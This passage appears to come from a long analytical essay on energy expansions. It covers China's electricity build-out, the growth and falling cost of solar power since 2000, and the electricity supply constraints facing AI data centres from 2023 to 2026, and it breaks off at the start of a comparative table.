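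Not all of that was waste. Peak demand reached 1,508 GW in the summer of 2025, and solar panels cannot help meet demand after dark. But thermal, hydro and nuclear plants had about 2,050 GW of capacity by the end of the year. The usable margin was smaller than these totals suggest, because some plants are always under repair, rivers run low, and one region cannot always send power to another. It was still large by the standards of most countries. Since 2024 the government has paid coal plants for being available, which spreads the cost of idle capacity across electricity users.

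Grid operators have also had to turn away wind and solar power when local demand was too low or transmission lines were full. They rejected about 17% of potential wind output in 2016. New lines reduced the problem, but an Ember analyst quoted by The Straits Times said low use of solar plants in the western provinces was one reason renewable output grew more slowly in early 2026.

The growth in power output also raised emissions. Coal-fired output rose from 992 TWh in 2000 to 4,775 TWh in 2020, according to EIA's *China increased electricity generation annually from 2000 to 2020* (2022). Carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by 40% between 2005 and 2025, but output more than quadrupled, so the power industry's total emissions rose from about 2.1 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year. Its emissions per person are now 2.2 times the world average, according to Ember's *China* (2026). Total emissions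 may have peaked, since coal output fell by 71 TWh in 2025 and thermal output fell another 0.1% in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026).

State companies bear much of the financial cost. The three grid companies made a profit of 155 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 4.95 trillion, a margin of 3%. National grid investment was four times their profit, so they had to pay for most of it by borrowing and by using money set aside to replace old equipment. They can bear such low returns while electricity sales keep rising, because new customers help repay the loans.

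Electricity use is now rising more slowly than planners expected. In July 2026 the Electricity Council forecast growth of 5% to 6% for the year, but use grew by 3.7% from January to October, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). Charging electric vehicles and running data services accounted for about a quarter of the increase.

Total energy supply rose by 2.4% in 2025, while electricity use rose by 5.0%, according to BOFIT's *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026). Coal, the largest source, did not grow. The gap between energy and electricity growth comes partly from real efficiency gains, since electric cars and heat pumps use less energy than the engines and boilers they replace, and partly from the counting rule, which lowers the total when solar power replaces coal.

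### Whether it was the fastest expansion on record

Since 2000, China's electricity system has grown faster than any other that was already large. American electricity use grew faster between 1902 and 1912, but from only 6 TWh. French nuclear output also grew faster in the 1980s, but it was one source replacing others. China's generation rose from its 2000 level to about 4,200 TWh in ten years, while American generation took 37 years to reach that amount from a slightly higher starting point.

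China's lead is even clearer in absolute terms. It added an average of 590 TWh a year from 2020 to 2025, more than seven times the American average in the 1960s. Measured as electricity, that is 2.1 EJ a year, well below the 5.5 EJ a year that oil added worldwide in the decade before 1973. By the substitution method it is 5.3 EJ a year, nearly as much as oil added.

China's large population explains much of the scale of this growth. From 2020 to 2025, China added about 420 kWh of electricity per person each year, nearly the same rate as French nuclear power in the 1980s and American electricity in the 1960s. The rates were similar even though the three countries used different technologies and had very different governments.

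Other countries could repeat standard designs and start transmission lines before the power plants, as China has, and they could buy equipment from Chinese factories instead of building their own. Most rich countries could also afford to spend 1% to 2% of national income on electricity, although construction costs them more. Quick access to land along thousands of kilometres of line is harder to copy, as is cheap credit without a government willing to carry the risk.

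Growing demand would be the hardest condition to reproduce. China's planners could risk building too much in the 2000s because industry soon used most of the extra capacity. If a rich country with flat demand built at the same rate, it would have idle plants within a few years, as the United States did after 1973, unless it closed old plants or found a very large new customer.

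## Solar power since 2000

World solar output rose from about 1 TWh in 2000 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, an average of 37% a year. Oil, American electricity and French nuclear power never grew that fast for that long. China now installs more than half of the world's new panels, but solar power first spread in Japan, Germany and other rich countries, whose governments subsidised it.

A solar panel is a set of silicon cells under glass. Light frees electrons in the silicon, and they flow out as an electric current. The panel needs no fuel and has no moving parts.

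### Output and yearly additions

The 2015 and 2025 figures below come from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), a report by the energy think tank Ember. The 2020 figure is also from Ember, as cited in Gulf News' *Global solar power tops 2,000 TWh*. The 2000 and 2010 figures are rounded, so the first two growth rates are approximate.

| Period | World solar output, TWh | Growth per year | Doubling time | Average yearly addition |
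|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | about 1 to 32 | 41% | 2 years | 3 TWh |
| 2010–2015 | 32 to 256 | 52% | 1.7 years | 45 TWh |
| 2015–2020 | 256 to 855 | 27% | 2.9 years | 120 TWh |
| 2020–2025 | 855 to 2,778 | 27% | 2.9 years | 385 TWh |

The growth rate fell by about half after 2015 and has been steady since, never dropping below 21%. Solar generation grew by 155 TWh in 2020, 331 in 2023, 479 in 2024 and 636 in 2025. Only coal has ever added more electricity in a year, when it rebounded from the pandemic in 2021. The 2025 increase was about 76 kWh for each person in the world, nearly twice what nuclear power added per person in its best year.

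Capacity has grown similarly. It took about ten years to rise from 100 GW in 2012 to one terawatt (1,000 GW), less than three more to reach two, and less than two more to reach three, according to pv magazine's *Solar crosses 3 TW threshold* (2026). The annual growth rate has hardly changed, even though each terawatt took less time to add than the one before. Growing tenfold in ten years and doubling in three both require growth of 26% a year, and growing by half in two years requires 22%.

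Fulghum and colleagues estimate that the world added 647 GW of solar capacity in 2025, while pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure of 605 GW. One common reason for such gaps is that some counts measure the capacity of the panels and others measure the capacity of the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid. Developers usually install more panels than the inverters can handle at full sun, so counts based on panels tend to be higher. China's additions in 2025 were 378 GW measured at the panels but 315 GW in the official Chinese count.

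Output grew by 30% in 2025, but installations grew by only 11%. Output grew faster partly because panels installed during 2024 worked for the whole of 2025. Capacity was about 2.85 TW at the end of the year, so another 647 GW would raise it by 23% in 2026. The increase may be smaller, because China installed only half as much from January to October 2026 as in the same months of 2025. To make up for the shortfall, the rest of the world would have to install over 50% more than it did in 2025.

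### Solar's share of electricity and of all energy

Solar met three-quarters of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025. It also supplied more than 25% of the growth in all energy, ahead of natural gas at 17%, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Solar's lead is less clear in the Energy Institute's data, where renewables together were the largest source of growth and solar accounted for 71% of their increase. Evans and Nam, using the same data, say only that wind and solar combined added more than any single fossil fuel.

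Solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 but a much smaller share of its energy:

10 EJ of solar electricity ÷ 600 EJ of total energy supply ≈ 1.7%

Solar's share of the world's energy is about a fifth of its share of electricity, for two reasons of roughly equal size. First, much of the world's fuel is used outside power stations, to run vehicles, heat buildings and feed furnaces. Including that fuel cuts solar's share by a factor of about 2.3, to 3.8% (25 EJ out of nearly 650) under the substitution method. Second, the Energy Institute now counts only the energy in the solar electricity itself, which cuts the share by another factor of 2.3.

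### How panels became cheap

The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, to $0.82 in 2013 (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). After inflation, it fell by a factor of more than 2,300, while coal cost about as much as it had in 1890.

The usual description of such a fall is a learning curve. If a panel costs C₀ when the world has made x₀ of them in total, then after it has made x the cost is

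C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

The learning rate L is the fall in cost with each doubling of x:

L = 1 − 2^(−b)

Our World in Data estimates that panel prices fell by about 20% with each doubling of world capacity, which makes b about 0.32. Suppose a panel costs $100 when the world has made 3 TW of them. At 6 TW it should cost

$100 × 2^(−0.32) ≈ $80

and at 12 TW about $64. The first of these doublings takes 3 TW of new panels and the second takes 6 TW, so a steady learning rate gives steadily falling costs only while production keeps growing.

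Farmer and Lafond's figures give a similar learning rate. Panel costs fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, while solar output grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. At that rate, output doubled in just under two years, and costs fell by about 18% with each doubling.

More recently, prices have fallen much faster than the curve implies. Fulghum and colleagues say that prices fell by 90% between 2015 and 2024. *The year sunlight went global* (2025) reports that capacity grew from roughly 230 GW to 2.2 TW over that period. That is a little over three doublings, which should have cut prices by about half. Part of the extra fall came from manufacturers selling at a loss, so it may not last.

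It is also unclear how much of the fall in cost came from production itself. Costs might have fallen with time anyway, because of research in universities and better tools from the computer-chip industry. Nagy and colleagues, cited by Farmer and Lafond, found that forecasts based on cumulative production were about as accurate as forecasts based only on the passage of time. The two methods predict nearly the same costs when production grows at a steady rate, but their predictions would differ if production sped up sharply. Building panels twice as fast would do little to make them cheaper sooner unless production drives the fall in cost.

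Production probably matters a good deal. The world installed roughly a billion solar panels in 2025, if each is counted as a large modern panel rated at about 600 watts. Factories can test a change on one production line and copy it to hundreds of others within months. By contrast, EDF built only 58 reactors in its whole nuclear programme, and it took years to learn whether a change had worked.

### Factories and solar farms

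Making a panel takes four main steps. A chemical plant purifies silicon into polysilicon, another factory melts it and slices it into thin wafers, a third turns the wafers into cells, and a fourth joins the cells into panels. In 2021 Chinese companies made about 80% of the world's polysilicon, 95% of its wafers, 80% of its cells and 70% of its panels.

Companies can expand solar manufacturing very quickly. A factory that assembles panels typically takes a year or less to build in China, while a polysilicon plant takes closer to two. The world's factories could make about 460 GW of panels a year in 2021 and more than 1,000 GW by 2024, with most of that capacity in China.

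Demand did not keep up. The 647 GW installed in 2025 would have used less than two-thirds of that capacity, and several of the largest Chinese makers have reported heavy losses. The surplus made panels very cheap. It also means the world could install 50% more panels each year without building another factory, so manufacturing does not currently limit growth.

Solar farms are quick to build for the same reason that panels are cheap to make, which is that the work repeats the same steps many times. A 100-megawatt farm has about 170,000 identical panels. Crews drive posts into the ground, bolt on racks, attach the panels and connect them to inverters. One faulty panel does not stop the rest from working. Most farms take less than a year to build, as China's record shows, though permits and grid connections can take much longer.

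The racks, wiring, land and labour for a solar farm have not become cheaper as fast as the panels, so panels make up a shrinking share of the cost. Further falls in panel prices therefore save developers less. If panels are a quarter of a farm's cost, a 20% fall in their price reduces the total by only 5%.

### Two forecasts that missed in opposite directions

The IEA underestimated the growth of solar power for many years. The central scenario in its annual *World Energy Outlook* often showed yearly installations staying roughly level, but each new edition had to start from a higher figure than the last. The agency says its scenarios show the effects of stated policies and are not predictions. That defence is partly fair, but governments and companies used the scenarios as forecasts, and the figures were repeatedly too low.

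Even the IEA's optimistic scenarios were too low. In 2014 it published a "high renewables" scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11% in an earlier version. If solar output and electricity demand each kept rising by as many terawatt-hours a year as they did in 2025, solar would pass 16% in 2030, twenty years ahead of the scenario.

Farmer and Lafond cited that scenario as a contrast to their own calculation, which simply extended past growth. They wrote that solar could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. An appendix makes clear that they meant 20% of total primary energy, a much higher target than 20% of electricity. They started from a share of 0.22%, with solar growing by 42.5% a year and total energy by 2.6%, and solved

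0.0022 × 1.425^t = 0.20 × 1.026^t

which gives t ≈ 13.7 years.

The projection used data from BP's annual review, which then used the substitution method, so it should be compared with solar's 2025 share by that method, 3.8%, rather than with 1.7%. Counted from 2013, the last year of the data, the same formula gives about 11% for 2025, roughly three times the actual share. To reach 20% in 2027, solar output would have to rise more than fivefold in two years. A forecast of 20% would be too high even for electricity alone, because another two years of 30% growth would take solar to only about 14%.

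The calculation failed because it assumed that solar would keep growing at its past average rate, which was set mostly while solar was tiny. Farmer and Lafond called the target somewhat arbitrary. They also cautioned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from a steady trend, and that a similar forecast for nuclear power in 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

They underestimated how fast panel prices would fall. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, which would have cut them by about 60% between 2015 and 2024, but prices fell by 90%. Panels became cheaper than they expected while output grew more slowly, which suggests that the price of panels was not the main limit on growth.

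If solar keeps growing by 30% a year, it will reach 20% of primary energy around 2032 by the substitution method. In that case, the extrapolation will have been about five years too early, but closer than the IEA's scenario. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, used data up to 2020 and an S-shaped curve, in which growth slows as a source gains share. He forecast 26 EJ of solar for 2025, close to the 25 EJ that the substitution method gives, and 53 EJ for 2030, which would mean growth slowing to about 15% a year.

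BloombergNEF, a research firm, expects more than 9 TW of solar capacity by 2036, according to Fortune (2026). Going from 3 to 9 TW in ten years means adding an average of 600 GW a year, slightly less than the world added in 2025. Forecasts that annual installations would stop growing have been wrong many times, but this one has better evidence, because installations in the largest market have already fallen and midday power has become nearly worthless in some places.

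### Nine more years at 30%

The world used 31,779 TWh of electricity in 2025. If solar output kept growing by 30% a year, it would equal that amount after

ln(31,779 / 2,778) / ln(1.3) ≈ 9.3 years

or in 2035. At 27% a year it would take about ten years. Electricity demand is also growing, by 2.8% in 2025, and if that continued solar would catch up with it in 2036.

In 2035 alone, solar output would have to rise by about 8,800 TWh, 14 times the 2025 increase. That would take roughly 9 TW of new panels, eight or nine times what the world's factories could make in 2024. Factory capacity more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, so making that many panels may be possible, although it would take a good deal of energy.

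But these totals don't show when the electricity is produced. Even if solar panels produced as much electricity as the world uses, they would still produce none at night.

### What would slow it

In May 2025 solar supplied 11% of the world's electricity overall and about a quarter at midday. If its share quadrupled, solar would cover all midday demand in a similar month. At its 2025 rate of growth, that would happen by about 2031. Extra panels would then add little unless people stored the electricity or shifted more of their use to midday.

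Some countries are much closer to that point. Hungary got 27% of its electricity from solar in 2025, and at 1 pm on an average June day solar supplied 91% of its generation. In Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, solar met around two-thirds of midday demand in the sunniest months.

Solar farms lower the price their owners receive for electricity long before they cover all midday demand. All panels in a region produce at roughly the same time, so each new farm adds to supply when power is already plentiful. As a result, the value of solar electricity can fall faster than the cost of panels. On sunny days in Europe, the price now often drops below zero, which means producers pay others to take their electricity. A developer who expects negative prices will need a subsidy, a fixed-price contract or a battery.

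Old power plants add to the problem. Indian coal plants have to keep running at midday so they can meet evening demand, and they cannot reduce output below a technical minimum. In the second half of 2025, this forced grid operators to turn away a significant amount of solar power.

Batteries are the most direct remedy. Battery packs for grid storage cost $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 45% less than a year earlier, and the world added about 250 gigawatt-hours of storage, 46% more than in 2024. Solar output rose that year by about 1,700 gigawatt-hours on an average day, so the new batteries could move about 14% of the increase to other hours. Moving half of it would have taken three and a half times as many batteries. If annual installations kept growing by 46% a year, they would reach that level in a little over three years.

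Chile and Australia added enough batteries in 2025 to move more than half of their new solar output to other times of day. Wasted wind and solar power in Chile rose by 8%, and Fulghum and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by 43% without batteries. They put the cost of solar power with enough storage to deliver it when needed at about $76 per megawatt-hour, and say this is cheaper than power from a new gas plant in countries that depend on expensive imported gas. The estimate draws on auctions in Saudi Arabia, India and Italy, which are all fairly sunny. Storing power from noon until evening does little for northern Europe in winter, when panels produce far less for months.

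Grids are slower to change, since even in China a long transmission line takes longer to build than a solar farm. Rooftop panels avoid some of this delay. In Pakistan, where households and businesses bought large numbers of cheap Chinese panels, solar's share of electricity rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 18.8% in 2025. Many of these systems are not connected to the grid.

Trade barriers keep the cheapest panels out of some markets. The United States has taxed Chinese panels since 2012 and later extended the duties to several Southeast Asian countries, so American buyers pay two to three times the world price. The federal government has also ended its support for renewable energy, and organised groups are trying to block new solar farms, according to ASME's *Infographic*. American solar output still rose by 28% in 2025, partly because panels are a small share of the cost of a solar farm there and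 demand for power is growing. But work on many of the new farms began before the support ended.

In poorer countries the obstacle is more often high interest rates, which make solar farms much more expensive because nearly all their costs come at the start. Fortune reports that poor countries' share of new installations has barely grown since 2020, even though panels have become much cheaper.

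## Power for AI data centres, 2023 to 2026

Data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers, have become a very large new customer for American power companies after nearly two decades of flat demand. The newest ones train and run AI models. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity.

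Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from about 415 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The 2025 total was 1.5% of the world's electricity and 0.3% of its total energy supply. The 70 TWh increase was about a ninth of the increase in solar generation that year. Data centres strain power systems because AI sites are growing very quickly and are concentrated in a few places.

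### Growth in demand

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November 2026, includes a satellite survey of 93 large AI sites. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when finished, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. *AI energy use*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers AI data centres of every size and puts their capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

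The IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the IEA had projected 950 TWh. The last row of the table uses an IEA forecast from PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026).

| Quantity | Period | Change | Growth per year | Doubling time |
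|---|---|---|---|---|
| World data-centre electricity | 2024–2025 | 415 to 485 TWh | 17% | 4.4 years |
| World data-centre electricity, projected | 2025–2030 | 485 to 1,000 TWh | 16% | 4.8 years |
| Capacity of 93 large AI sites | 2024–2026 | about 1.7 to 17 GW | 216% | 7 months |
| Capacity of the largest AI site | since mid-2024 | | 130% | 10 months |
| American electricity use, projected | to 2030 | | about 2% | 35 years |

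Like solar power, the AI sites started from almost nothing. Data centres also have more capacity than they use. The world's data centres now have about 120 GW of capacity, which would use 1,050 TWh a year at full power, more than twice what they used in 2025. Part of the gap comes from capacity added since then, but the IEA expects a similar gap in 2030, with 240 GW of capacity using 1,000 TWh, less than half the maximum. Owners fill a new building with servers gradually, and they often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

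Forecasts in gigawatts are therefore easy to misread. CSIS reports that more than 80 GW of American data centres could open by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running nonstop for a year uses only 701 TWh. The two figures are consistent only if the 80 GW excludes cooling and other overheads, and even then the servers would have to run almost constantly.

American electricity use should grow by about 2% a year to 2030, with data centres responsible for around half of the increase. On a total of roughly 4,400 TWh, 2% is almost 90 TWh a year. The country added nearly as much each year in the 1960s, when electricity use grew by close to 7% a year and the economy was several times smaller.

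Power for data centres is much harder to supply in the places where they cluster. CSIS expects nine states to host 70% of American data-centre capacity by 2030, with Northern Virginia alone reaching 20 GW or more. One campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, should draw 1.2 GW. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now deliver at peak demand.

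### Why a growing fleet has little to spare

American generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but CSIS finds effectively no spare capacity nationally. A grid has to meet demand at its peak, so planners count only the capacity they can rely on when demand is highest. PJM, which runs the grid between Chicago and New Jersey, counts 95% of nuclear capacity, 84% of coal, 78% of gas, 34% of onshore wind and 13% of solar. Closing 10 GW of coal plants therefore removes 8.4 GW of dependable capacity, which would take 65 GW of solar to replace.

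CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that dependable capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have fallen. The calculation is rough, because solar power contributes more to meeting peak demand on grids where the peak comes in the afternoon, and batteries can move its output to the evening. But the trend is probably right, since most of the new plants were wind and solar and many of the closed ones burned coal.

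Plenty of generating capacity is unused outside the peak hours. American coal plants had a capacity factor of 42% in 2023, down from 61% in 2014. Running today's 188 GW of coal plants at the 2014 rate would produce another 310 TWh a year, well more than all American data centres used in 2023. Wartime utilities met much of their new demand this way. But running coal plants more would not help much at the peak, when most working ones are already running, and CSIS warns that heavier use would wear out old plants sooner.

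Owners have also put off closing coal plants. In 2023 analysts expected 70 to 100 GW of coal capacity to close by 2035, and new plants would have had to replace that capacity. Keeping the coal plants open lets new plants supply data centres instead, but most of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old and will still need to be replaced later.

### How long a new plant takes

Building a power plant in the United States involves roughly the same steps whatever the fuel. The grid figure in the table is a median for all kinds of plant. The permit times are typical values, but they vary a good deal between states.

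| Step | Gas plant | Solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Land near a pipeline and an air permit, often a year or more | Much more land and local approval, often a year or more |
| Grid study and agreement | 34 months | 34 months |
| Main equipment | Turbines ordered in 2025 arrive after 2028 | Panels arrive within months |
| Construction | A year at the fastest | Usually less than a year |
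| Grid upgrades | Months to several years | Months to several years |

Developers work on several steps at once, so a project takes less time than the sum of its steps. The median wait for interconnection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). A solar farm that takes a year to build spends about a fifth as long in construction as the 2023 median wait. A developer who ordered gas turbines in 2025 could not expect power before 2030, even if the plant took only a year to build.

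The grid study is slow partly because of how the queue works. The grid operator first adds the new plant to a computer model of the hour of highest demand. If the plant would overload a line or a transformer, the operator estimates the cost of upgrades, and the developer decides whether to go on. A second study covers the physical connection and results in another bill. If the developer accepts that too, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts work.

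Grid operators mostly handle connection requests in order of arrival, and a request costs little. Developers can therefore ask for connections at several places and keep the cheapest, or join the queue before they have a customer. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can invalidate the studies of projects later in the queue, because the operator assumed that the departing project would pay for certain upgrades. In one extreme case, a new study raised the upgrade bill of a 242-megawatt wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running.

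Longer waits encourage more speculative requests, which make the waits longer still. Many operators now ask for larger deposits and study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal does less damage. Works in Progress argues that these reforms do not fix the main fault, that valuable projects have to wait behind trivial ones, and proposes auctioning faster studies to the highest bidders. An auction would discourage developers from queuing projects they do not expect to build, but it would not speed up transmission construction, which power developers in one survey named as the main cause of delay.

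Data centres wait in a separate queue, which has many of the same problems. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, some wait up to seven years for power. Texas had 143.5 GW of data centres asking to connect in October 2025, while its record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. If developers withdrew those requests as often as they have withdrawn others, about 40 GW would remain, nearly half the record.

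### Turbines and transformers

American companies once met rising demand quickly by building gas plants, putting more than 220 GW into service between 2001 and 2005, or 44 GW a year. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, in August 2026 they had plans for about 180 GW more to supply data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity. At the pace of the early 2000s, they could build all of it in about four years.

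Data centre developers cannot currently buy all the gas turbines they need. World orders rose 70% in 2025, and CSIS reported that year that the three main makers, GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens, were quoting deliveries beyond 2028. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) reports that the IEA expects late turbine deliveries to delay much of the planned capacity. The manufacturers could build more factories, but orders collapsed after the last boom, and a factory needs many years of sales to pay for itself.

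Every large power plant and data centre also needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Large ones are custom-made, and buyers commonly wait two years or more for them. Solar farms need them too, so a developer can have panels installed but be unable to connect them. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists turbines and transformers as bottlenecks, along with grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together.

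### Colossus

The AI company xAI avoided most of these delays at Colossus, its first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. It moved into an empty factory in 2024 and says it had the first machines running after 122 days. The grid could supply only 8 MW at first, so xAI installed gas turbines beside the building, eventually reaching 422 MW of capacity. The turbines, many of them rented, came on trailers, and their electricity cost far more per unit than electricity from a large power station.

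xAI planned to switch to grid power after the local utility had upgraded its lines, and to keep the turbines only for emergencies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region, approved 150 MW in November 2024. By then the data centre had been running for months.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and xAI first ran the turbines without an air permit. The company and the county health department relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines totalling 247 MW, and local groups appealed. The legal process began after the computers were running, so it had little effect on the opening date.

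For its second project, Colossus 2, xAI again generated its own power, with turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW. xAI had gone from 8 MW of grid power to nearly a gigawatt in about two years, which is very fast for a single company. But it used an existing building, existing gas pipelines and already-built turbines, so other companies can copy the method only while spare turbines are available.

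### Other ways round the grid

Works in Progress reports that companies are considering off-grid power for 62% of data centres, either to start sooner or to be more reliable. The IEA's satellite survey found that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned American on-site gas projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, a small part of the capacity companies have announced.

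On-site plants also need more equipment than a grid would need to meet the same demand. When a turbine fails, a grid can draw on hundreds of others, but an isolated data centre needs its own spares. AI servers make it harder to run without a grid because their power use can swing by more than half of its maximum within a second. The IEA calculates that such a data centre needs 30% to 70% more gas capacity than its demand, so a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. When turbines are scarce, a company that leaves the grid may therefore save time but worsen the shortage for others.

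Batteries can smooth the swings within a second and carry a site through short interruptions. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Batteries produce no energy, so they help most at sites that already have a grid connection but cannot use all of it at busy times.

Technology companies have also signed contracts to reopen closed nuclear reactors. Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835-megawatt (MW) unit at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart in 2028. The Palisades plant in Michigan has about 800 MW, and the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, whose restart was still undecided when CSIS wrote in 2025, has 600 MW. Together, the three would supply fewer than two sites the size of Abilene. No other closed reactors can be reopened, because their owners have dismantled too much of them. CSIS expects little from new reactor designs until the mid-2030s,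 and nothing in the French and American records suggests that large reactors could be ready sooner.

Flexible demand could supply far more, and it needs hardly any new equipment. Grids have idle plants and lines for most of the year. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing American system could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity at the busiest times:

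0.0025 × 8,760 hours ≈ 22 hours a year at full power

In practice, a data centre would cut part of its power use over more hours, or run on batteries and generators. The estimate compares supply with demand in each region but does not model whether every local line could carry the extra power. Even if only half of the estimated power proved usable, that would be 38 GW, more than the world's total AI capacity at the end of 2025.

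Data-centre owners have been reluctant to accept power interruptions, and utilities have had few rules for offering interruptible connections, but this is changing. The Texas grid operator already connects power plants quickly if their owners accept that it may cut their output when lines are full, and several governments now favour data centres that can use power flexibly or bring their own. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in grid queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). The agency thinks that better grid technology and flexible connections could let up to 1,600 GW of them proceed.

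Companies can also split computing across several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that no single grid would have to supply all the power. Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because moving data between distant computers adds work and cost.

### Local opposition and electricity bills

Opponents of data centres complain about noise, water, pollution and, increasingly, electricity prices. The complaint about prices is easy to understand in the PJM region, where electricity suppliers pay power plants at auction to be available in future. The cost of this rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. Works in Progress attributes much of the rise to the slow queue for connecting new projects to the grid, and says the cost would have been 63% lower if the grid operator had connected 30% of the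 renewable projects that had been waiting longest.

The IEA has not found a clear relationship between data centre growth and higher electricity prices. A new customer that uses spare capacity and pays its share of the grid's fixed costs can lower everyone else's bills. But if the utility must build new lines and plants for that customer and spreads the cost over all its customers, bills go up. Both happen, which may be why an average over many places shows little effect.

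Households could also end up paying for equipment that data centres turn out not to need, a risk that prices do not yet reflect. In the 1970s American utilities built plants for demand that never came, and their customers paid for many of them. Today's forecasts are based on queues that contain many duplicate projects, and on the assumption that investors will keep paying for AI. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. It notes that this spending now depends on outside lenders and shareholders, who could change their minds faster than a utility can finish a power plant. Some regulators want data centres to commit to paying for new equipment whether or not they use it.

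Pollution is a stronger objection in places that rely on gas. On paper, data-centre companies have bought enough renewable power to cover nearly half of their electricity, but coal and gas plants supply about 60% of what they actually use. The IEA expects fossil-fuel emissions from powering data centres to rise 70% by 2030. Opposition can delay a project as much as a missing transformer can, because a local moratorium stops work even if the developer has the equipment.

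### Whether power is the limit

CSIS calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing. It says the largest technology companies have more advanced chips than they can power, and developers now care more about how soon a site can get electricity than about what the electricity costs. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also expects every future data centre to be limited by power, and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Both executives are well placed to know, but they also want governments to approve power projects faster, which gives them a reason to stress the problem.

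Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the bottleneck, but argues that the country has enough power and cannot connect it to the people who want it. CSIS disagrees, because it counts the power available in the hour of highest demand each year. The Duke estimate suggests that both can be right, because the shortage is real for data centres that need full power at every hour but much smaller for those that can go without it for the equivalent of a day a year.

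Epoch AI went further in December 2025 and argued that power is less of a bottleneck than almost everyone thinks. The cost of the Abilene campus shows why that is plausible. It should cost well over $40 billion, mostly for equipment that will be out of date within several years. Spread over five years, that is at least $8 billion a year. Running 1.2 GW all year takes 10.5 TWh, and at $76 per megawatt-hour, the price of solar power with storage in sunny countries, the electricity would cost

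10.5 million MWh × $76 ≈ $0.8 billion a year

Doubling the price of power would raise the yearly cost by about 9%, while leaving the finished equipment idle for a year would waste $8 billion. A company in that position can outbid almost any other buyer for turbines, batteries or a place on the grid, and can afford power sources that would be far too expensive for a steel mill.

Paying more cannot immediately increase the supply of turbines, and a buyer who gets one sooner may delay another buyer. The cost argument therefore applies better to the AI industry than to the power system as a whole. But it explains why capacity at the largest sites rose tenfold in two years while the queues were getting longer.

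The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is also evidence that power is not the only constraint on AI. The IEA expects this shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Some companies may lack the power to run chips they already have, while others may have unused power because they can't get enough chips. The IEA has barely changed its projections for 2030 despite a year of booming investment, because it expects shortages of both power and chips to persist.

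The evidence up to 2026 supports Epoch AI's view of total capacity and CSIS's view of individual sites. The availability of power determined where companies built and delayed many projects, but AI capacity still grew faster than any energy source in this history. Supplying enough power will be harder over the next few years. If the largest site keeps doubling in size every ten months, it will need about 10 GW by the middle of 2029, which is a third of New York State's peak demand and more than the whole Stargate project plans to have by then.

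## What limited each expansion, and which limits AI could relax

Weak demand ended or slowed more of the seven expansions than any shortage of fuel, equipment or labour did.

| Expansion | Starting size | Best sustained growth per year | Years sustained | What ended or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal | 65 million tons in 1854 (1.9 EJ) | 3.7% | 19 | Slower growth in demand; deeper, more expensive mines |
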